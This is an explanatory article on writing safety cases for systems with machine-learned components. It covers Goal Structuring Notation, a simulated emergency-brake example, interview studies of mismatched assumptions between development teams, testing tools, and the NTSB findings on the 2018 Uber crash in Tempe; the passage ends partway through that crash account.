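# Structuring safety cases for systems that embed learned components

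## What a safety case is and what a learned component changes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write one so that a regulator, a customer or a colleague can follow the reasoning and challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to railways, aircraft, medical devices, oil platforms and cars. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments of the same form about security, availability or any other property.

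The claim is what the writers assert about safety. The evidence is the tests, analyses and records they rely on, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Writers sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline for advanced AI models in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

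Even a complete safety argument rarely proves its claim. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the form to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in the 1950s how evidence can make a conclusion more probable without making it certain. A critic can rebut such an argument with evidence that the claim is false, such as a logged incident of a failure the writers had ruled out. A critic can also undercut it by showing that the support does not bear on the claim, perhaps because the tests used a different version of the product. Mismatched assumptions between teams tend to undercut an argument, because the test results are genuine but describe a system or setting other than the one in use.

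### A small argument about a camera and a brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of an emergency brake, the part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The brake, called SMIRK, exists only in a simulator, where it assists a driver on rural roads. When radar tracking predicts a collision with an object in less than four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, the car brakes at full power. A further check rejects images unlike those in the training data.

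The team identified two hazards: the car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for no reason, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but also more controllable, because the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has no chance to react to ghost braking. The controllability rating for a missed pedestrian therefore assumes that the driver is attentive enough to brake.

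Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the usual way to draw such an argument. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, defines six core symbols. The table uses all six to show a much reduced version of the SMIRK argument.

| Label | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle): a claim | The car brakes automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
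| C1 | Context (rounded box) | Driver assistance on rural roads, within the stated operating domain |
| St1 | Strategy (parallelogram): the reasoning step | Argue over each hazard, missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| A1 | Assumption (oval marked A) | The radar detects every pedestrian on a collision course |
| G2 | Goal | The camera component recognises pedestrians when the radar data put a collision less than four seconds away |
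| J1 | Justification (oval marked J) | Calculated braking distances support the four-second threshold |
| G3 | Goal | The camera component rejects false alarms from images unlike its training data |
| Sn1 | Solution (circle): a reference to evidence | Test report on pedestrians missed within 50 m; limit 7% |
| Sn2 | Solution | Test report on false alarms per image within 80 m; limit 0.1% |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to whatever supports it. Here they run from G1 through St1 to G2 and G3, and from those to the test reports. Lines with hollow arrowheads attach context, assumptions and justifications. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

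An assumption attached to a goal or a strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, and authors need not repeat it lower down. Assumption A1, whose wording here is illustrative, follows from a design in which the camera component examines only objects that the radar has already detected. A1 therefore applies to the miss-rate report at the bottom of the diagram, but a data scientist who opens only that part won't see it, and can report a low miss rate that leaves out every pedestrian the radar missed.

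The working group warns that documenting an argument in GSN does not make it true. Having a safety case does not make a system safe either. Hawkins cites the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and essentially a paperwork exercise.

### Why the usual software argument does not carry over

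*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the established process for conventional critical systems such as autopilots. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do there, look for hazards, turn them into safety requirements, and check that the requirements cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. The safety case is the argument that all this work was sufficient.

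By their account, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification. The faults arose earlier in development, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Learned behaviour undermines both specification and verification, because engineers can seldom explain how a trained network works in every circumstance. It therefore weakens verification, the step with the best record, without improving the steps that were already the most error-prone.

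Developers can write a specification for an ordinary brake controller, such as a rule to brake below a certain distance, and a reviewer can compare the code with it. Nobody can write out the rule that separates pixels showing a pedestrian from pixels showing a traffic cone, so developers collect labelled examples instead. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this data as the component's specification, which is always incomplete because no team can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an image between two training images should get an answer between theirs. Training can also produce the right answers for bad reasons. The same publication mentions a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

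A team that chooses training data is therefore setting requirements without writing them down. If it gathers only summer images, it has assumed something about when and where the car will drive. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) gives the selection of training data as an example of how assumptions about the context of use stay implicit. Security certification has the same gap. Under Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, a claim can be a list of permitted key sizes that a tester checks one by one. According to *SoK* (2026), it remains unclear what a requirement for a classifier should state or how it would be tested.

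Developers create some of this gap themselves by abandoning requirements engineering. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) attributes this widespread practice to a belief that machine learning is an entirely new form of software. SMIRK lends that complaint some support, since its developers wrote quantified requirements for both the component and its data. They could not write a rule that determines the correct output for each image, so the data replace that part of the specification, and people still have to write the rest.

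Those numbers bring in statistics, which conventional software assurance largely avoids. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation guidance sets numerical failure targets for hardware but deliberately sets none for software. For software it demands a more rigorous development process as the consequences of failure grow. Pai expects regulators to want both for learned components. This may seem odd, because a trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic: the same image always gets the same answer. The probability comes from the inputs. In Pai's definition, simplified,

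P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a network misses 2% of pedestrians in daylight and 20% at dusk. If one pedestrian in twenty appears at dusk, the overall miss rate is 2.9%, which is within SMIRK's 7% limit. If half appear at dusk, the rate is 11%, which exceeds it. A change in the conditions of use can therefore break the limit without any change to the network, and the people who would notice that change are not the people who trained the network.

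A target can also contain assumptions about use that are easy to miss. Pai's example is an aircraft braking system whose camera must recognise "No Entry" signs at airports. The safety assessment allows a failure probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight for missed signs, then halves it, assuming that an average flight encounters two such signs. At airports with twice as many signs, the same calculation would halve the target again.

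Even when two figures for missed pedestrians appear in the same document, an engineer cannot work out one from the other without knowing how the misses cluster. SMIRK's requirements include the 7% limit on misses within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five images, the component must also miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image. If misses in successive images were independent, a 7% miss rate would satisfy that second condition in only about 96% of sequences. They are probably not independent, since a pedestrian looks much the same a tenth of a second later.

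Verification has to rely mostly on testing. In 2025 the National Academies committee judged that methods for proving properties of neural networks could handle only networks orders of magnitude smaller than the perception models then in use. Even if those methods scaled, somebody would still have to state formally what it means for an image to contain a pedestrian. Test results, however, hold only for conditions like those of the test. The committee cites medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital, whose error rates rose when they were deployed among a very different mix of patients. A system can try to detect that it has left its operating domain (the conditions, such as weather, place and speed, for which its designers intended it), but if it uses a learned vision component to detect fog, that component will make mistakes too.

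Hand-written software also has mismatched assumptions. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls a system that Garlan and colleagues assembled in the 1990s from components designed for reuse, several of which had been written on the assumption that they would control the program's main loop. Their developers had documented them in good faith but had not known that this detail would matter. A learned component has more assumptions that can go undocumented, and many of them are in a dataset that the other teams may never open.

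### Who knows what

*Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) distinguishes the data scientists who build the model from the software engineers who integrate it into a larger system and the operations staff who deploy, run and monitor that system. These groups often use different processes and different words for similar things, so one group can easily make a wrong assumption about something another group knew or controlled.

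For the brake, the data scientists would know which roads, seasons and kinds of pedestrian the training images cover, how good the labels are and where the misses cluster. The engineers would know that the camera component acts only on radar detections, how many images per second the computer can process and how long the car takes to stop. Operations staff would know where the cars actually drive, which software version each one runs, and whether a garage has replaced a windscreen and shifted the camera. The claim that the car will brake when necessary depends on all of these facts, and no single group knows them all.

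Different authors use "operator" for different parties. Bloomfield and Rushby mean a trained person at the controls, such as a pilot. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists operators among the recipients of a system, alongside integrators, which suggests that an operator there is an organisation. Lewis and colleagues use "operations" for the staff who deploy and monitor a system. From here on, a "human operator" is the person who supervises or uses the system while it works, "operations staff" are those who deploy, run and monitor it, and a "deploying organisation" is the body, such as a hospital, that puts a bought system into use.

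### Three ways to divide a case

If each group needs different parts of the argument, it makes sense to divide the safety case. People have proposed quite different ways of dividing it, under similar names.

Different kinds of readers can each have their own view of a safety case, showing selected parts of the same argument. Hawkins proposes something similar, separating the claims about operation so that the people who run the system can concentrate on them.

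Modules owned by different teams are separate arguments with their own authors. Contracts link them by recording which claims in one module support claims in another.

Safety cases written by different organisations need not share any document. For example, a camera supplier, a carmaker and a fleet company may each argue that their own part is safe. Under the working group's guidance, someone should manage the relationship wherever one case depends on another.

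It is unclear whether any of these arrangements reduces the failures that mismatched assumptions cause. A view for data scientists that leaves out the radar analysis may also leave out assumption A1, the one thing in the analysis they needed to know. Modules and contracts require teams to write down what they rely on, but teams can't write down dependencies they haven't noticed. Separate organisations may also have commercial reasons to disclose little.

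Different kinds of evidence address different parts of that question. Interviews can show which assumptions go wrong in practice, but not what would have prevented the trouble. Crash investigations can trace a single mismatch through to an injury, but they cover only failures bad enough to investigate. Design proposals show that a structure is possible, and case studies show whether a team could use it and how much effort it took. Without a comparison group, neither can show that failures decreased. Controlled experiments can provide that comparison, though usually on smaller tasks than those in real projects. The safety cases that laws require and companies publish show what organisations write when approval or reputation depends on it.

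## What practitioners report about mismatched assumptions

Between November 2019 and July 2020, Lewis and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute interviewed 20 people who had built or deployed working systems with learned components. They asked for examples of mismatch, which they define as a problem that has a negative consequence, arises because a data scientist, software engineer or operations staff member assumes something incorrect about part of the system, and could have been avoided if someone had shared information.

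Two researchers judged each passage of the transcripts separately, and a third resolved their disagreements. They identified 140 mismatches and 232 instances of information that nobody had communicated, which they sorted into seven categories. One mismatch could involve up to three missing pieces of information, so the percentages in the second column are shares of the 232 instances.

| Part of the system | Share | Leading gaps (share within the category) |
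|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and test data (17%); specifications and interfaces (17%) |
| Operational environment: the computers that run the model in use | 16% | Runtime metrics, logs and user feedback (54%); available computing resources (32%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%); success criteria (26%) |
| Raw data, the source of the training data | 10% | How, when and where the data were collected (48%); meaning of fields and missing values (31%) |
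| Development environment: the engineers' tools for integration and testing | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%); specifications of neighbouring components (40%) |
| Operational data: what the model processes in use | 8% | Statistics on the data (37%); details of the data pipeline (21%); sources (21%) |
| Training data | 6% | How the raw data were prepared (62%); statistics on the data (23%) |

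The trained model comes first partly because it is the main thing data scientists hand over to engineers, and partly because it has nine subcategories, compared with three for the operational environment. Among individual items, the most frequent gap was runtime metrics, or measurements of how a model behaves in use, with 20 examples. Test cases and model specifications followed with about 14 each.

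*Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, a Software Engineering Institute blog post about the study, reports that the gap in runtime metrics arose because data scientists assumed the operations staff knew what to monitor and were already collecting the data, while the operations staff did not know what to monitor. One data scientist told the interviewers that when a model made a bad prediction in production, the data scientists had to investigate, but they could not reproduce the event without the original input. For the emergency brake described earlier, this would mean investigating a missed pedestrian without the camera image.

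One team tried to reproduce in Python a model that data scientists had developed in R. The two languages' libraries handled decimal numbers slightly differently, which caused errors that an engineer had to trace. An operations interviewee described prototypes that received their data through a long chain of processing steps. After deployment, the data came straight from the sensor, so someone had to rebuild the chain on board, with many chances to get a step wrong.

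Giving engineers test data didn't always help either. Some received test sets with no faulty inputs and nothing unlike the training data. These sets also specified exact outputs where a range of acceptable outputs would have suited a learned component better.

### Different roles, different priorities

Lewis and colleagues then asked 31 people to rate how important it is to share each of 34 kinds of information. The respondents were 16 data scientists, 10 software engineers and a combined group of 5 operations staff and managers. The table gives the number in each group who rated an item "important" or "very important". The interview counts marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

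| Information | Examples in interviews | Data scientists (of 16) | Software engineers (of 10) | Operations and other (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime metrics | 20 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Test cases and data for the model | 14 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Origin of the raw data | 11 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Model's programming language and tools | 10 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Model's evaluation metrics | about 9 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
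| System configuration the model needs | about 4 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Format and meaning of operational data | 3 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Version of the training data | about 2 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Rate at which operational data arrive | about 1 | 11 | 10 | 4 |

Every data scientist wanted evaluation metrics, such as the rate of false alarms. Every engineer wanted test cases and the rate at which data arrive, but five data scientists did not think the rate was important. All five people in the operations group wanted to know what system configuration the model needs, but a quarter of the data scientists did not. These differences suggest one way mismatches arise, since people are unlikely to write down what they do not expect anyone to need. However, the groups are very small, and one changed answer in the operations group would move its figure by 20 percentage points.

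Runtime metrics had the most examples in the interviews but also the most "not important" ratings in the survey. Lewis and colleagues attribute these ratings to the shortage of respondents from operations, but that explanation doesn't fit their figures well, because the operations group rated runtime metrics lower than either of the other groups did. This is weak evidence, since the operations group had only five people, some of them managers. Lewis and colleagues also suggest that teams pay attention to developing a model and much less to improving it after release. If so, this matters for safety cases, because teams would need runtime metrics to learn that the mix of inputs had changed.

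By contrast, everyone gave the format and meaning of operational data the top rating, but there were only three examples. The researchers suggest that many teams already know this format well because their raw data come from the same source. Another possibility is that people document it because everyone agrees that it matters.

The survey is a weak check on the interviews. The researchers sent it only to the interviewees and asked them to pass it on within their organisations. Interviewees gave 15 of the 31 responses, so it would have been surprising if the respondents had rejected the list.

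### A count of preventable problems only

The 140 mismatches do not show that better communication would prevent most failures of systems with learned components, because Lewis and colleagues included only problems that sharing information could have solved. They left out problems such as a data science team not having enough data to train the model properly, as well as problems internal to data science, engineering or operations. The count would be the same however many problems they left out, so it does not show what share of failures better communication could prevent.

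Even for those 140, the claim that sharing information would have helped rests on hindsight. The interviewers asked what information would have avoided the trouble, and people who know how a project went wrong can usually name the missing fact. Beforehand, that fact would have been one of hundreds, and somebody would have had to notice it and act on it.

The researchers had also taken a position before the interviews began. A month earlier, in October 2019, *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt, 2019) argued that mismatches severely limit the use of machine learning in the public sector. The researchers gave interviewees slides with examples of system elements, and drew the first version of their categories from the same slides. Both the earlier position and the slides may have affected which cases people thought of and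 how the researchers grouped them, though they don't make the reported cases doubtful.

All the interviewees were current or former contacts of the researchers, and most were data scientists. When the researchers asked them to suggest operations staff for the survey, most could not identify anyone in that role on their team. The interviewers partly made up for this by asking interviewees about information they had failed to provide as well as information they had not received. The only requirement for the systems was that they be in real use, so they were not necessarily safety-critical. Mismatched assumptions typically led to poor accuracy, slow systems and extra code to connect incompatible parts. Evidence about injuries has to come from crash investigations.

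### From written descriptors to negotiated tests

Lewis and colleagues planned to have teams record their assumptions in machine-readable descriptors, files that list the attributes of each part of the system. Software could then compare the files. The researchers would write each known mismatch as a condition on the attributes. A condition might compare the sum of two attributes with a third, to check whether the model and its data pipeline together need more memory than the onboard computer has, or it might check whether two attributes are equal, such as the programming languages used on either side of a handover.

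A third kind of condition uses a statistical test to compare the training data with the data in use. The researchers' example is the chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For each category of input, O is the number observed in use and E is the number expected from the training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the brake's training images show dusk. If 80 of 1,000 images from the road show dusk instead of the expected 50, χ² is 18.9, far above the conventional alarm threshold of 3.84 for two categories. But χ² is also 18.9 if 5,300 of 100,000 images show dusk instead of 5,000. The first change, from 5% to 8%, could noticeably affect the miss rate, while the second, from 5% to 5.3%, hardly matters. The test also assumes that images are independent, which successive video frames are not. So the software can report that the data differ, but people still have to think of recording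 the light level beforehand and decide how large a difference would invalidate the safety argument.

The institute built the descriptors, and *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) lists eight of them, along with an open-source tool called TEC for entering, sharing and checking the information. The seven categories from the interviews are still recognisable, though "task and purpose" has become "system context", which now includes risks, and the data pipeline has its own descriptor. According to the institute's blog post, each group would fill in the parts it knows: data scientists the trained model and training data, operations staff the production environment and production data, and engineers the development environment. This divides the documentation by author, as modules of a safety case do, but everyone can see all the descriptors,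 so readers do not get separate views. The Software Engineering Institute's *TEC* page explains how to install the tool but gives no figures on mismatches it has caught.

Some of the same people then took an approach that relies more on meetings. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) presents Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE), a process and software library developed with the US Army. One problem it is meant to prevent is a model that is accurate enough but too slow for the product because nobody told the data scientists about the time limit.

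In the 2023 version, the model's developers first agree on an accuracy goal with the people who will use it, then improve the model until it beats an agreed baseline. A second negotiation covers requirements that come from the surrounding system, such as robustness and running costs. The team writes these down as a specification, a list of properties the model must have. For each property, it defines a measurement and a validator, a small function that compares the measured value with an acceptable range. For the emergency brake, the property might be that the model detects nearby pedestrians. The measurement would be the miss rate within 50 m, and the validator would check that this rate does not exceed 7%. The library stores the results and combines them into a report.

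According to the MLTE documentation, the current process keeps this outline but makes the negotiation continuous. Teams use a "negotiation card" to record what they agree, with a metric and a baseline for each goal. One example on the card is a system that must identify a particular person's voice with more than 90% accuracy. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents PerSpecML as a complement to MLTE. PerSpecML is a method for listing typical concerns before a team sets such goals.

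A team can fill in the descriptors without talking to anyone, a weakness that MLTE addresses. MLTE produces evidence for a safety case, but someone still has to write the argument. Under MLTE, a model counts as ready for production when it meets the requirements the team defined, so someone must also show that those requirements cover the hazards.

Maffey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had not yet completed an initial empirical evaluation. In 2024 Lewis reported that the Army's AI centre used MLTE in developing its models "with very positive feedback and results", but she gave no numbers. She also described a follow-up project that aimed to shorten the time between the government judging a system ready and the system passing all its operational tests. Measuring that time would test the idea better than user feedback does, provided that there were comparable projects without MLTE.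 The Software Engineering Institute's *Updated Machine Learning Test and Evaluation Tool and Process Adds Major Features* (2025) shows that development continued, but new features are not evidence that failures have become less common.

### When people know but cannot act

A second interview study suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people in 28 organisations, from start-ups to large technology companies. They did not limit the study to problems that sharing information would have solved. Grace Lewis co-authored both studies, so they are not fully independent.

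Some of the problems practitioners reported are mismatched assumptions in the strict sense. In one organisation, the model and product teams had different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this late in the project, after much back and forth. Several labelling companies that received the same unclear instructions produced widely different labels. Data scientists used "performance" to mean accuracy, while many engineers take it to mean response time. One model team did not know the intended target domain and so could not decide which data were in scope. In a safety-critical system, that team would be choosing training data without knowing the operating domain that the safety case assumes.

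In other cases, somebody knew about the problem but lacked the power to fix it. One project manager wanted to promise a product with no false positives, which the data scientist knew was impossible. Another data scientist had no say in which data the product team chose. A third could not get data from the company's data warehouse team because the benefit to the business was hard to measure. Nahar and colleagues found that disagreements over training data were the most common complaint, and that model teams usually had little bargaining power in them. Recording in a training data descriptor that the data were inadequate would not get the team better data.

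In 14 of the 28 organisations, the team built the model first and then designed a product around it. In 12, the product came first, and 2 followed no clear order. Starting with the model reverses the established order for critical systems, where hazards and requirements come first. Even where the product came first, teams often did not translate its requirements into clear requirements for the model. The requirements model teams did receive rarely went beyond accuracy and data security.

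Sometimes nobody was responsible for testing the whole system. Several model teams said their responsibility ended when they delivered a model they had evaluated for accuracy, while several product teams had no plan for testing the product with the model inside it. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected telemetry (data sent back from the product in use), and their model teams could not always see it. These telemetry findings support the interview count for runtime metrics over the survey ratings.

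Nahar and colleagues recommend documenting expectations, involving data scientists early, budgeting for data, hiring engineers and assigning responsibility for tests. Their sample included few managers and no clients or dedicated data experts, and in several organisations they interviewed only one person. Developers on government projects declined to take part more often than others.

### Later studies of the same teams

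These interviews describe how teams worked in about 2020, and some of the details have probably dated. Lewis and colleagues expected problems with programming languages to shrink as teams began to run models as separate services, which other software can call whatever language they are written in. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries and found that separate services had become the main way to deploy models. They also found that many models in production had no monitoring, and that projects often had unclear goals and poor communication. The most frequent problem in the 2019–20 interviews thus seems to have lasted longer than the programming-language problem, which had an easy technical fix.

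For *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, Busquim, Araújo and colleagues (2024) ran two focus groups with five data scientists and two engineers. The participants considered collaboration especially important for arranging access to data and deploying the model. They thought clear responsibilities and concise documentation would help, but the study did not test this. The paper also summarises work by Mailach and Siegmund, who identified 17 recurring bad practices in bringing learned components into production and traced most of them to how organisations are set up, which is consistent with the complaints about bargaining power.

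Studies of general AI development include few safety-critical systems unless researchers look for them. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), which studies developers who build on existing models, only 12.5% of the systems interviewees described were safety-critical. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) is more relevant to systems that need safety cases, because its 16 interviewees, from nine organisations, include nine who work on automotive and other safety-critical AI. However, it focuses on data quality, which is only part of what Lewis and colleagues counted. Its published list of interviewee roles includes engineers, a product owner and a quality lead, but again no operations staff.

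Two other recent studies cover a wider range of people and workplaces. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners in the European Union, including data labellers, compliance officers and legal staff. It uses "operational" to describe the roles of data collectors and labellers, not those of people who run a finished system. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) examines collaboration and communication in a semiconductor company that mainly makes hardware. None of these studies substitutes for the larger replication, with a better balance of roles, that Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2021.

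### How safety-case practitioners find hidden assumptions

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people who write or assess safety cases, including two assessors from a US certifying agency. Seven valued the clear structure of a safety case because it helps developers and assessors communicate. Three said that writing one made their teams think more rigorously. A safety analyst said that setting out the argument leads the writer to notice an assumption and ask, "But do we have evidence that it is true?" If this experience is typical, writing the case may prevent some mismatches before anyone else reads it.

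The participants considered size the greatest difficulty, because people struggle to find their way around a large case, particularly in diagram form. The second greatest was keeping the case up to date as the software changes. Five of the nine recommended combining diagrams with text and tables, and one analyst used only small diagrams, each with an explanation around it. These complaints are a good reason to give readers smaller pieces of the case, provided each piece keeps the assumptions its reader needs.

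Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years in assurance. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, and several regarded open discussion between reviewers and authors as essential. One thought that people trusted peer review more than they should. Only five described checking at each step of the argument whether the lower claims support the one above. Nine used checklists, often based on a published standard. A checklist can remind a reviewer to look for a topic but can't establish that the reasoning about it is sound.

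Twelve participants had used defeaters, which are written doubts about a claim, its evidence or the reasoning between them. In the brake example, a defeater might read "unless the radar misses pedestrians in heavy rain". One participant's organisation first tried the method after writing several safety cases for successive releases, and found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, roughly a dozen of which had no easy fix. This is one person's recollection, and any thorough second reading might have revealed some of the 25, but it suggests that a complete and reviewed safety case can contain many hidden problems. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly warns that safety cases often contain implicit assumptions that create false confidence if reviewers overlook them. Some organisations look for defeaters only once, while others return to the riskier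 parts of the case.

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of calculated confidence scores, which combine numbers assigned to pieces of evidence into a score for the top claim. Only two had used such a method on a real system. The critics doubted that anyone could choose the input numbers reliably. Some argued that a baseless number is worse than none, because readers who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one too. The scores also can't account for mismatched assumptions that nobody wrote down, because they are computed from the written argument.

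Thirteen participants named extra work as a barrier to checking a case more thoroughly, and twelve named poor guidance. Seven mentioned safety culture, including organisations that see safety work as a hindrance. Only six had used the results of such checks to support a deployment decision, while fourteen had used them to communicate with managers, customers or other stakeholders. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and recorded only their roles in preparing a case, such as reviewer or auditor. The results therefore don't show whether data scientists or operations staff took part in the reviews, although those are the people most likely to recognise a wrong assumption about their own work.

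Information can also fail to pass between companies. Diemert and colleagues recount that in 2008 Törner and Öhman interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish automotive companies. The engineers worried that suppliers, to protect their intellectual property, would withhold technical details needed for a safety case. Practitioners may also withhold information from outside readers. Some who used defeaters were unsure whether to leave resolved ones in the final document, because readers unfamiliar with the method might take them as signs of weakness. A separate view for those readers would avoid that misunderstanding, but if it omitted the resolved defeaters, a regulator reading it could not check how well they had been resolved.

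## What crash investigations show about mismatched assumptions

Two crashes of automated cars have unusually detailed public accounts because investigators obtained the vehicles' logs and questioned the companies' staff. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco, in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her.

### Tempe, second by second

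The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, not to assign legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. At 9:58 p.m. the car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

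| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
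| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
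| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The human operator takes the wheel |

The vehicle had slowed slightly by 1.5 seconds before the impact because the software had already planned a right turn. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### A new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted where an object would go by combining its earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. The software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started again.

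This explains the pattern in the table. After each new label, the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough for the software to predict a direction, it predicted that she would move along the road, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

Path prediction depended on the classifier giving an object the same label for long enough to measure its movement. Before the emergency began, no label had lasted longer than 1.1 seconds. The NTSB does not identify the teams, so it is unclear whether different people built the classifier and the prediction software. If so, the prediction team was relying on an assumption that the classifier's developers could have checked in their logs. A safety case could have stated it as "the classifier keeps an object's label stable for long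 enough to predict its path". A person pushing a bicycle, who resembles two classes, would have been a good test of that assumption.

The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use a person's measured speed to predict such a crossing, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Yet Uber trained its human operators for this situation, using motorised dummies on a closed course to simulate pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed people to use the crosswalk.

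The prediction software's designers assumed that pedestrians would cross at crosswalks, or that the classifier would recognise those who didn't, but the operators had seen people cross elsewhere. Uber's stated limits on testing covered speed, road type, weather and road surface. If the operating domain had also included "pedestrians cross between junctions, including at night", a reviewer could have asked which part of the system dealt with these pedestrians.

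### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it called for braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or for a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software then held back the brakes for one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

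If the danger remained afterwards, Uber's software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, by design, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Removing the delay would not have been enough on its own. Under the limit on how fast braking could change, the time needed to go from no braking to the maximum was

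7 m/s² ÷ 5 m/s³ = 1.4 seconds,

and only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking within those limits would still have left an impact at about 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash Uber removed the delay and raised the second limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

### The operator as the safeguard

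The human operator was the main protection in an emergency. The software's designers assumed that the operator would be watching the road and would brake without being told to. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

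Her supervisors had reason to doubt that operators were always attentive. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, and between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber used the recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors checked recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

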